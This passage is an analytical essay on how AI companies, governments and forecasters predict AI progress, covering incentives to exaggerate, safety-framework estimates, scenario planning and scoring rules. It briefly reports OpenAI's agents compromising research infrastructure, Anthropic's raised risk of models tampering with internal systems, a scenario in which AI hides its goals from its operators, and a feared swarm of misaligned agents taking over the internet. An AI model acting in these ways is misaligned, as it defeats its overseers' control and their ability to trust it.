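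In a second post, Redwood Research tried to make the earlier date scorable. It would count the forecast as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI was obviously unable to automate AI research, most other remote scientific work, or most remote office jobs. Redwood Research gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If we trust the two equally at first and the forecast fails, our trust in Redwood Research should rise to 0.94/(0.94 + 0.50), or about 65%. If it succeeds, our trust in Anthropic should rise to about 89%. One failed forecast would therefore be only modest evidence against Anthropic's judgment.

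Amodei described a powerful AI that could prove unsolved theorems, and by December 2026 Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the AI he described will probably arrive later than he forecast. Redwood Research calculated that to stay on schedule, AI would have to be completing most engineering tasks that take people many months by September 2026. That month, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

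Progress has still been faster than Redwood Research expected. Redwood had extended METR's trend and expected AI to complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. According to Anthropic, METR had already found by June that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. So far, progress has been slower than the company forecast but faster than the outsiders' trend, and the expert panels described earlier often expected even slower progress.

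Leaders of other companies have also made predictions that didn't come true on time. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. Two years later, the best model METR had measured could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took people about an hour and a half or less, so the forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading.

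Some predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, according to Lockwood, whose website collects such remarks. That means late 2032 if "a few" is three, and 2038 if it is five. In 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability and a date. In May 2026 he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

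Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that progress had been about what he expected, give or take "a year or two", according to Patel's transcript. Nobody could score a prediction about the next three to six months with a margin that wide, though it may be fair for a ten-year forecast.

### Why early dates pay

Investors will pay more for profits that arrive sooner. Suppose a company would be worth $1 trillion on the day its AI can do most office work. Investors who want a return of 20% a year should value the company today at about $694 billion if that day is two years away, but at only $162 billion if it is ten years away. If investors can't judge the date for themselves, a company leader who predicts an early one can raise more money.

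The timing of some announcements fits this. Altman announced dates for automated AI research on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned in June 2026 that AI might soon improve itself with little human help. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a technology analyst as saying that the latest very large first funding rounds went to startups working on self-improving AI. But AI companies frequently make announcements and raise money, so the two will often coincide by chance.

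There is less evidence about hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive believes that forecasts of AI timelines have greatly affected people's career choices, and someone who expects decisive progress within three years has a reason to join a leading company now. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. A forecast of early progress may attract people mainly when they also trust the company to act well.

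Leaders may also sincerely believe their dates. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to start AI companies, just as a bridge with an accidentally low cost estimate is more likely to win funding. Founders' forecasts would therefore be earlier than average even if everyone were honest. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to realize that more data and computing power would keep improving AI. By his account, they predicted around 2019 that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Those predictions came true, but we have only his recollection of them. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought Anthropic's June report contained "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

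A company's spending is an imperfect guide to what its leaders believe, because a company can believe its forecast and still be cautious. Critics have pointed out that Anthropic doesn't buy as much computing power as it would need if AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" were about to arrive. But suppose a company thinks there is a 70% chance that next year's revenue will be $100 billion and a 30% chance that it will be $30 billion. If it commits to spending $90 billion on computers, it has, by its own estimate, a 30% chance of going bankrupt.

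Exaggeration can also do harm. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on people trusting what it tells them about AI. If a company's predictions come true later than it said, investors may lose money and complain, but a government may also stop believing the company and ignore a correct warning.

Outsiders have reason to give insiders' forecasts some weight, but not to adopt them. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* notes that some company researchers its forecasters respect predict automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters do. The forecasters treat this as weak evidence because many other researchers expect it later.

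### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made one of its forecasts into a goal. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

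The published measurements show that OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the second figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Some of the most persuasive evidence is anecdotal. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

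But OpenAI doesn't say what share of few-day tasks the agents must complete to reach the goal. If they could complete 40%, whether they had reached it would depend on whether the definition means "some" tasks or "most".

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 67%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. OpenAI describes its methods as preliminary and says the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

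A company that wants a stricter test could write one in advance. For example, it could ask whether agents will finish, without help, at least half of 100 randomly chosen tasks that each took its researchers two to four days, with outsiders judging the results. The answer would then depend much less on how anyone later defined "intern".

Even a clear success would be weak evidence of OpenAI's skill at prediction, because the company could assign more staff and computers to the project as the deadline approached. As with the chip industry's roadmap, the public date may also have helped the forecast come true. Meeting the deadline would be better evidence that OpenAI can complete its own projects than that it can forecast things outside its control, such as a rival's progress or the damage from a cyberattack.

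Critics should also be careful about punishing a missed target, because a company that fears a bad score might be more reluctant to pause work for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. If that pause had delayed the intern until October, the forecast would have been wrong because of a sensible decision. A company could avoid this problem by forecasting when the intern would arrive if no safety problem interrupted the work.

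### Estimates inside safety frameworks

Safety frameworks need forecasts because safeguards take time to build. Most use warning levels instead of dates, but these also depend on forecasts. Suppose a company measures danger by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and needs eight months to prepare its safeguards. If that length doubles every four months, the company must set its warning level at a quarter of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the warning level can be about 45% of the dangerous level.

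According to Anthropic, the trend has sped up from doubling every seven months to doubling roughly every four. A company that had used the old trend to set a warning threshold eight months ahead would have only about four and a half months to prepare.

In its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop, so that there would be time to prepare. Google DeepMind relied on frequent testing in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, and aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. This approach also depends on a forecast that a model won't go from harmless to dangerous between two tests.

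The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to estimating when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, but they don't have to score it later. Companies give the frameworks containing these estimates to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may not be able to score the estimates.

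Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mostly concerns the company's existing models and expresses likelihoods in words. For example, it describes severe hidden misalignment across all kinds of situations, meaning goals or behavior that the models' developers did not intend, as "very unlikely". If the models are misaligned in this way, it describes safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10% and "somewhat likely" to mean 55% to 75% will put the chance that the models are misaligned and the safeguards fail between 0.25% and 4.5%.

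Anthropic revises its judgments when they look wrong. After several security incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk that models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also downgraded a verdict from February and disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But readers can't tell from a change from "very low" to "low" how far off the earlier estimate was.

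METR (2026), an outside organization, reviewed the report's section on automated research in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other confidential data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether the removals affected its conclusions. This is a much better check than a company grading itself, but METR was reviewing a judgment about existing models, not scoring forecasts of future ones.

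Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. A company may have good reason to change a threshold if it learns that the old one measured the wrong thing. But nobody can fairly score an estimate of when models will cross the original threshold unless the company keeps reporting on it.

The closest thing to a public track record is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which archives the company's former safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of defeating its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and marked the goal complete on October 6. Unlike the intern goal, this one had a specific standard of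 comparison. But Anthropic again judged the result itself, and the goal concerned its own work, not when models would become dangerous. There seems to be no public record of how accurately companies have predicted that.

### Forecasts bought in confidence

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says its work has informed frontier AI companies' decisions about their safety frameworks, but it can't share most of the details. So far, the work has mainly been about how AI might help people carry out biological or cyber attacks, and which safeguards would work. The institute shows its donors more of the evidence.

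A company might buy such forecasts to look responsible, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. But a company that wants to impress the public would normally publicize its forecasts. Keeping them secret is therefore some evidence against this explanation, unless the company wants to impress its own board or a regulator who can see them.

Two less flattering explanations fit confidential forecasts better. A company could keep a respected institute's forecast on file in case something goes wrong, as pension trustees keep their consultants' advice. It could also publish the reassuring estimates and keep the alarming ones private. The critics who replied to the chief executive had a different worry. One thought that companies ignored their own frameworks when profits were at stake, and that advice from superforecasters, who tend to give low estimates of catastrophic risk, might have made the frameworks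 worse.

However, ordinary confidentiality is reason enough to keep a forecast private. A detailed forecast of how AI could help someone make a weapon might describe the easiest way to make one, and a forecast about an unreleased model would reveal its abilities to competitors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that a company may hesitate to be the only one sharing data on how far AI has automated its research, because regulators and the public would then judge it alone.

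Secrecy is compatible with all of these explanations, so we can't use it to determine which is right. We would learn more from what a company did after receiving an unwelcome forecast. If it added safeguards or delayed a release, it was probably using the forecast to make decisions.

### Playing danger down or up

Critics accuse AI companies of understating risks so they can release models, and also of exaggerating risks to get regulations that suit them. A company could do both by calling its own models safe while warning about AI in general.

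In a January 2026 essay, Amodei himself described AI companies as a source of risk and called for close scrutiny of how they are governed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his concern that the money at stake will tempt the industry's leaders to downplay risks and hide warning signs. Anthropic was slower than METR to see that a threshold might have been crossed, as we would expect of a company that understates danger. But this is a single judgment about a borderline case, and METR agreed with Anthropic's most important conclusion.

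A company has less reason to deny a danger if admitting it does the company little harm. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its framework, and restricted where researchers could run it. The computing power that the analyzed projects devoted to models of this class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers' shift to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Delaying a release would hurt a company much more, so we expect the pressure to deny a danger to be strongest just before a release. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on any system that it can't make sufficiently safe, and wants the law to require companies to report their progress toward self-improving AI.

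Critics mostly accuse Anthropic of exaggeration, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay read partly as a "positioning statement". *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

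Amodei replies that Anthropic has warned about risks even when this brought accusations of hype, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His proposals are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than these assurances. He wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A speed limit would bind the fastest company first, so it is an odd choice for a leader that only wants to hold back its rivals. But it could still help a leader by making it harder for others to catch up.

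Anthropic's public statements match the pattern critics describe. The company rates the risk from its present models as low, while in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But an honest forecaster who thought AI was improving very quickly would say the same things. If capabilities double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and the safety of today's model is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

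Amodei's warning covers March to September 2027, but it will be hard to score because he said that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, and the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. A test of whether agents can take over a large simulated network would come closer to settling the question, if someone outside the company graded it against criteria written in advance.

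## Forecasts about AI used by governments

Governments have reasons to be careful about what they forecast, even though they don't raise money by predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon. The industry will complain immediately if officials restrict AI too early, and officials may have to explain themselves after a disaster if they act too late. The main official publications on AI's future describe several possible futures without estimating how likely each one is.

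### What the official publications contain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written for governments that had met at a summit in Britain in 2023. It reviews the evidence on AI's abilities and risks but makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm.

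Some of the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues cite can be scored. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. Experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027. AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, but Bengio and colleagues leave out the deadline for this forecast and describe the period only as "the next few years". They also calculate that if the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks of several hours, with 80% success, by 2027. That turned out to be too slow, since METR reported a figure of just over three hours in May 2026.

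For the longer term, they use four scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, used information up to October 2025, and could not rule out any of the four scenarios. They assigned no probabilities because they considered the future too uncertain, although the experts mostly expected something like the middle two.

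An annex links each scenario to the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. The starting point is OpenAI's GPT-5, which could handle tasks that take a person 217 minutes. The last column below shows how long it would take to get from there to 12 hours if the first doubling takes the usual seven months.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Growth in task length | Time to reach 12 hours |
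|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much like today's | Stops after one doubling | Never |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 14 months |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator | Doubles every seven months | About 12 months |
| Progress accelerates | A human-level remote worker | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Just under 12 months |

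AI had reached 12 hours by February 2026, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The OECD published its scenarios that same month, about six months after GPT-5's release. The first scenario's ceiling of about seven hours was therefore already too low, and progress had been faster than in any of the four scenarios. AI could still plateau at a higher level before 2030, and Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative. We can see the error only because they attached numbers to the scenarios.

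The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, published its own five scenarios in June 2026. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and few firms adopt AI, to "Take-Off", in which AI surpasses human experts and hides its goals from the people who run it. The office wants government departments to use the scenarios as a "shared baseline", much as a firm's departments plan with the same sales forecast. It describes them as tools for testing policies and says their likelihood is "outside the scope" of its work.

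However, some of the office's key findings are forecasts. The office writes that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", although the OECD had considered a halt plausible four months earlier. It also expects AI to become the main source of growth in British productivity. That claim would be easy to score if it came with a date and a probability.

The Government Office for Science developed an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 and published it as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. More than 70 experts took part. They started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a sensible way to choose scenarios that make people think, but it doesn't favor the most likely ones.

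When the office revised the set in 2026, it replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because by then AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It couldn't score the earlier set because that set had no probabilities, so we can't tell how well the experts of 2023 judged AI's future.

State AI institutes also publish assessments, which may contain no forecasts. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI agents use outside tools. From December 2024 to July 2025, it increasingly found new finance interfaces that let agents take actions such as transferring assets, rather than just read data. This finding is useful to a regulator, but it includes no prediction that could be checked for accuracy.

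### Experts whom officials can name

These publications rely on many of the same people. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios, and six of the others were senior advisers to the report. An eighth expert worked for the AI Security Institute, which provided staff for the report's secretariat and helped write the British scenarios. Agreement among the three publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

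A minister who relies on these forecasts can point to famous professors and dozens of governments if something goes wrong. Anonymous forecasters with better Brier scores would offer less protection, just as an unknown adviser protects a pension trustee less than a leading consultant does. But it is only an inference that officials choose forecasts for this reason. Hobbs and colleagues say they chose their experts for their deep knowledge of computer science or robotics, and give no forecasting records for them. They may have thought that knowledge of the field was a good enough guide to accuracy, and in the 2022 tournament experts were less wrong about AI than superforecasters. Britain closed its internal forecasting platform, but the reason is unclear, so the closure doesn't settle what motivates officials either.

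### Blame now and blame later

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, writes in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that if powerful AI arrives and a government isn't ready, the harm will be "vivid and attributable". The costs of too much caution are often "diffuse and delayed", since nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Officials who fear blame are therefore likely to be too cautious.

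But some costs of caution fall immediately on particular companies. A company that has to postpone a product knows how much money the delay will lose it and can complain right away. Suppose a minister expects to stay in office for three years and thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 1% a year. By that estimate, there is about a 97% chance of no disaster during the minister's term, but companies will complain as soon as the minister proposes a rule. A minister who cares only about avoiding blame may therefore do too little to prevent a disaster. After a disaster, the minister would probably face pressure to be more cautious, as intelligence agencies do after missing a threat.

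None of these publications measures how officials respond to such pressures, so we can't say which one usually has more influence. Scenarios without probabilities protect officials from both. Whatever happens by 2030, nobody can accuse the Government Office for Science of a false alarm or a missed warning, because it never said which scenario it thought most likely. That doesn't show that the office left out probabilities to protect itself. Its stated reason is that calculating probabilities doesn't remove the uncertainty when even the range of outcomes is unknown.

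### RAND's advice

RAND recommends that governments use forecasts in much the same way. It considers trends in computing power and investment fairly robust evidence about where AI is heading, but it considers forecasts of specific dates for AGI weak evidence. It therefore advises planners not to build policy around a single date or probability. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and RAND thinks planners should prepare in the same way for AGI arriving early.

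RAND's report also recommends that forecasters be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. One of its examples is FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The report itself falls somewhat short of this ideal, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, though human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text.

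RAND's other main recommendation is to ask conditional questions. A government can't decide whether to require safety tests just from knowing that the chance of a major AI accident is 20%. If the chance would be 19% with the tests, they are hardly worth having, but if it would be 8%, they may be worth a great deal. The British scenarios don't include this information because their writers deliberately left out any response by the British government, so departments have to estimate for themselves how much a policy would help.

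Conditional forecasts can mislead too. For example, governments might require tests mainly when AI already looks dangerous. Forecasters might then correctly give a 30% chance of an accident if a testing law passes and 15% if it doesn't, even though the law makes accidents less likely. It would be better to ask how the law would change the chance of an accident at a given level of AI capability and public alarm.

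### Planning without probabilities

Governments can make some decisions without estimating probabilities. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a center for testing AI models. The center would save $60 million if AI progress stalls, $300 million if it continues and $1 billion if it accelerates. The government would lose at most $40 million and could gain $900 million, so it may reasonably build the center without deciding how likely each future is. RAND recommends investments of this kind, including technical staff and better monitoring.

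Other decisions depend on probabilities. Suppose a retraining program costs $2 billion, and would save $3 billion if AI quickly replaces many workers but nothing otherwise. It is worth the money only if the chance of rapid replacement is above two-thirds. A government that has only scenarios must still decide whether to fund the program. If it decides by expected cost, its choice will imply a probability that it never wrote down and that nobody can score.

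RAND partly addresses this by recommending triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Later in the report, however, RAND warns against treating such indicators as "trip wires", and it doesn't want governments to commit in advance to particular responses. It argues that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and that policy didn't change dramatically in response to any of them.

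There are good reasons for this caution. The danger from a new hacking ability, for example, depends on how well defenders can use it too. But officials who only wanted to avoid being held to a commitment would also prefer triggers that don't require them to act. A government could show that this isn't its motive by publishing the probability that AI will reach each trigger by a certain date, while remaining free to decide how to respond. It could score those forecasts within a year or two. Deep uncertainty is a good reason not to give a precise probability for the state of the world in 2040, but it doesn't justify avoiding questions about next year's AI models, because forecasters as a group have answered such questions fairly well.

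### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor both contributed to the international report. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to justify costly restrictions to the people affected, so if it restricts AI because of a forecast, it has to explain where the probability came from. They see three ways to justify such a probability and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

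One way to estimate a probability is to count how often similar events have happened. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters of AI extinction have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and past accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

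Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the danger because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as asteroid size increases. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good track record. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. We can't tell which of them to believe from how well they forecast elections or benchmarks.

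Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never says less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which is better. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and if those questions were all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Track records can therefore show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks in general. However, nobody has 800 independent questions that resemble human extinction, so in practice track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates that risk.

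Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Officials may also misread the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance of AI doom at 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower.

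One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high.

Refusing to act on a risk also implies something about its probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the government values the loss at only $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output. By expected cost, the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above

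$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%.

A government that rejects the safeguard is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point, unless it doubts that the safeguard would work or has some other objection. The median expert's and median superforecaster's estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both are high enough to justify buying it. Unreliable estimates can therefore be good enough for a decision when all the reasonable ones lie on the same side of the break-even point. That is not quite the case here, because some superforecasters put the risk at almost zero.

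Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on people who want the state to limit others' freedom, so only they must justify their numbers, not people who want to leave things as they are. This is a principle about the proper use of power, and it is a stronger argument against a ban on AI development than against a requirement to test models. It is also disputable, because people who develop dangerous technology impose a risk on others who never agreed to it.

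Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Governments need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which they can't work out from a single probability of doom. They would have to compare the policy with a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe, but that world is unrealistic because companies already want their products to do as customers ask. In the example above, the claim that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk may be even harder to justify than the estimate of the risk itself.

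On the whole, Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that no published extinction probability should determine a policy on its own. They don't show that governments can make policy without judging the risk. They are more favorable to forecasts of AI's economic effects and of its performance on realistic tasks, where forecasters can build a track record.

### Tracing a decision

The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 is a chance to check whether published forecasts influence governments. Some forecasts were published too late to have influenced the order. The British scenarios appeared three days after it, and the Forecasting Research Institute also published its panel's survey on major AI risks after the order.

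The international report and the OECD scenarios had been available since February and may have shaped officials' general views, but neither was much help with this decision. The international report, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends no policies, and its list of governments that nominated advisers doesn't include the United States. The OECD scenarios describe what AI may be able to do by 2030, not how dangerous a particular model is.

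An order about two existing models is more likely to have come from tests of those models, or intelligence about them, than from a long-range forecast. That would fit RAND's recommendation that security policy respond mainly to abilities AI has already demonstrated. There is no public evidence that a published forecast informed the order, but officials may have used unpublished ones.

The Government Office for Science says that British departments have used its earlier scenarios to test their policies, but its foreword gives no example of a policy that changed as a result. The American order would have been a good test of the new scenarios. Those with the most widespread use of AI assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. The office mentions that the United States might restrict access, but mostly in its outlook to 2040 or in the Take-Off scenario, where AI surpasses human experts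 from 2029. A department deciding how soon to prepare for losing access would have needed a probability and a date.

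## Paying forecasters for accuracy

A department that wants a probability and a date has to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Meteorologists worked out how to do this in the 1950s for questions like whether it will rain tomorrow. Their method works less well for AI, because many of the important questions concern rare or distant events, or events that the forecast may help prevent.

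### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster's report can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting p, and any other report does worse by (p − q)² on average.

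A firm could pay $100 for a perfect score of 0, nothing for a score of 1, and proportional amounts in between. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance but says 90% would then earn $4 less on average than by saying 70%. The firm would encourage lying if it instead subtracted $1 for every percentage point between the forecast and the outcome, though that rule looks just as fair. Someone who believes the chance is 70% would expect to lose $42 by saying so and only $30 by saying 100%.

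Paying forecasters by Brier score rewards honesty only if they have no larger interest in the number they report. If a consultant who believes 70% could win $1,000 of new business by saying 90%, the firm would have to raise the top payment from $100 to more than $25,000 per question to make honesty the better choice. No plausible payment would matter to a chief executive whose prediction that powerful AI will arrive early adds billions of dollars to the company's value.

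Cautious people may also move their forecasts toward 50% to avoid the risk of a bad score, since a forecast of exactly 50% guarantees a payment of $75. Organizers can prevent this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize, so that a forecaster who would have received $91 gets a 91% chance of winning instead. This works because everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize, however they feel about risk. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to earlier researchers.

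### Very small probabilities

The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to distinguish between small probabilities. Someone who believes that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance but reports 1% has exaggerated the risk tenfold, yet expects to lose only (0.01 − 0.001)² ≈ 0.00008 points. If each question pays up to $100, that is less than one cent.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, the same exaggeration costs

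0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.007.

The two rules use different units, so it is fairer to compare each loss with the loss from an ordinary lie, such as saying 60% when one believes 50%. The penalty for the tenfold exaggeration is less than a hundredth of the penalty for the ordinary lie under the Brier score, but about a third of it under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score also penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it. Someone who believes 1% but says 0.1% loses about 0.014, twice as much as someone who believes 0.1% but says 1%, whereas the Brier score penalizes both errors equally.

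Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance scores minus infinity if it happens, and nobody can pay an infinite penalty. An organizer can refuse forecasts below, say, 0.01%, but the largest possible loss is still enormous compared with the usual payment. An adviser who can't afford that loss may prefer to gamble by reporting too low a probability. Suppose an adviser believes that a disaster has a 1% chance each year but reports 0.1%. There is about a 95% chance that no disaster happens during a five-year contract, and in that case the adviser will score slightly better than a colleague who honestly reported 1%. If the adviser can resign instead of paying the penalty when a disaster does happen, the rule doesn't protect against such underreporting.

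### Contests with one prize

Outside laboratory experiments, few organizations pay forecasters by their scores. Most hold contests instead, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to administer. But contestants want the best score, and reporting what they believe doesn't always give them the best chance of winning.

Suppose two forecasters compete on one question, and the first believes the event has an 80% chance while the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so they have a 20% chance of winning by their own estimate. Reporting 91% instead raises that to 80%, because they then win if the event happens. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that people who care about their rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities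 than they believe.

Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of winning, even if that means exaggerating. The machine learning company Kaggle holds an annual contest to predict college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said in an interview that he estimated each team's chances, modeled what his rivals were likely to submit, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The Good Judgment Project also chose its superforecasters by rank, but its forecasters probably had less reason to exaggerate. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score on every question, and the tournament had hundreds of questions, so a lucky gamble on a few would have had little effect on the overall score.

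Exaggerated forecasts can sometimes help the buyer. In a later model by Lichtendahl and colleagues, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones. This can happen because an average is often too cautious. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify 85%. But a buyer can collect honest forecasts and make their average more extreme afterwards. Witkowski and colleagues note that methods of this kind consistently beat simple averages.

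They prove that no contest can fully remove the incentive to misreport if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters, each has a chance of winning of

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

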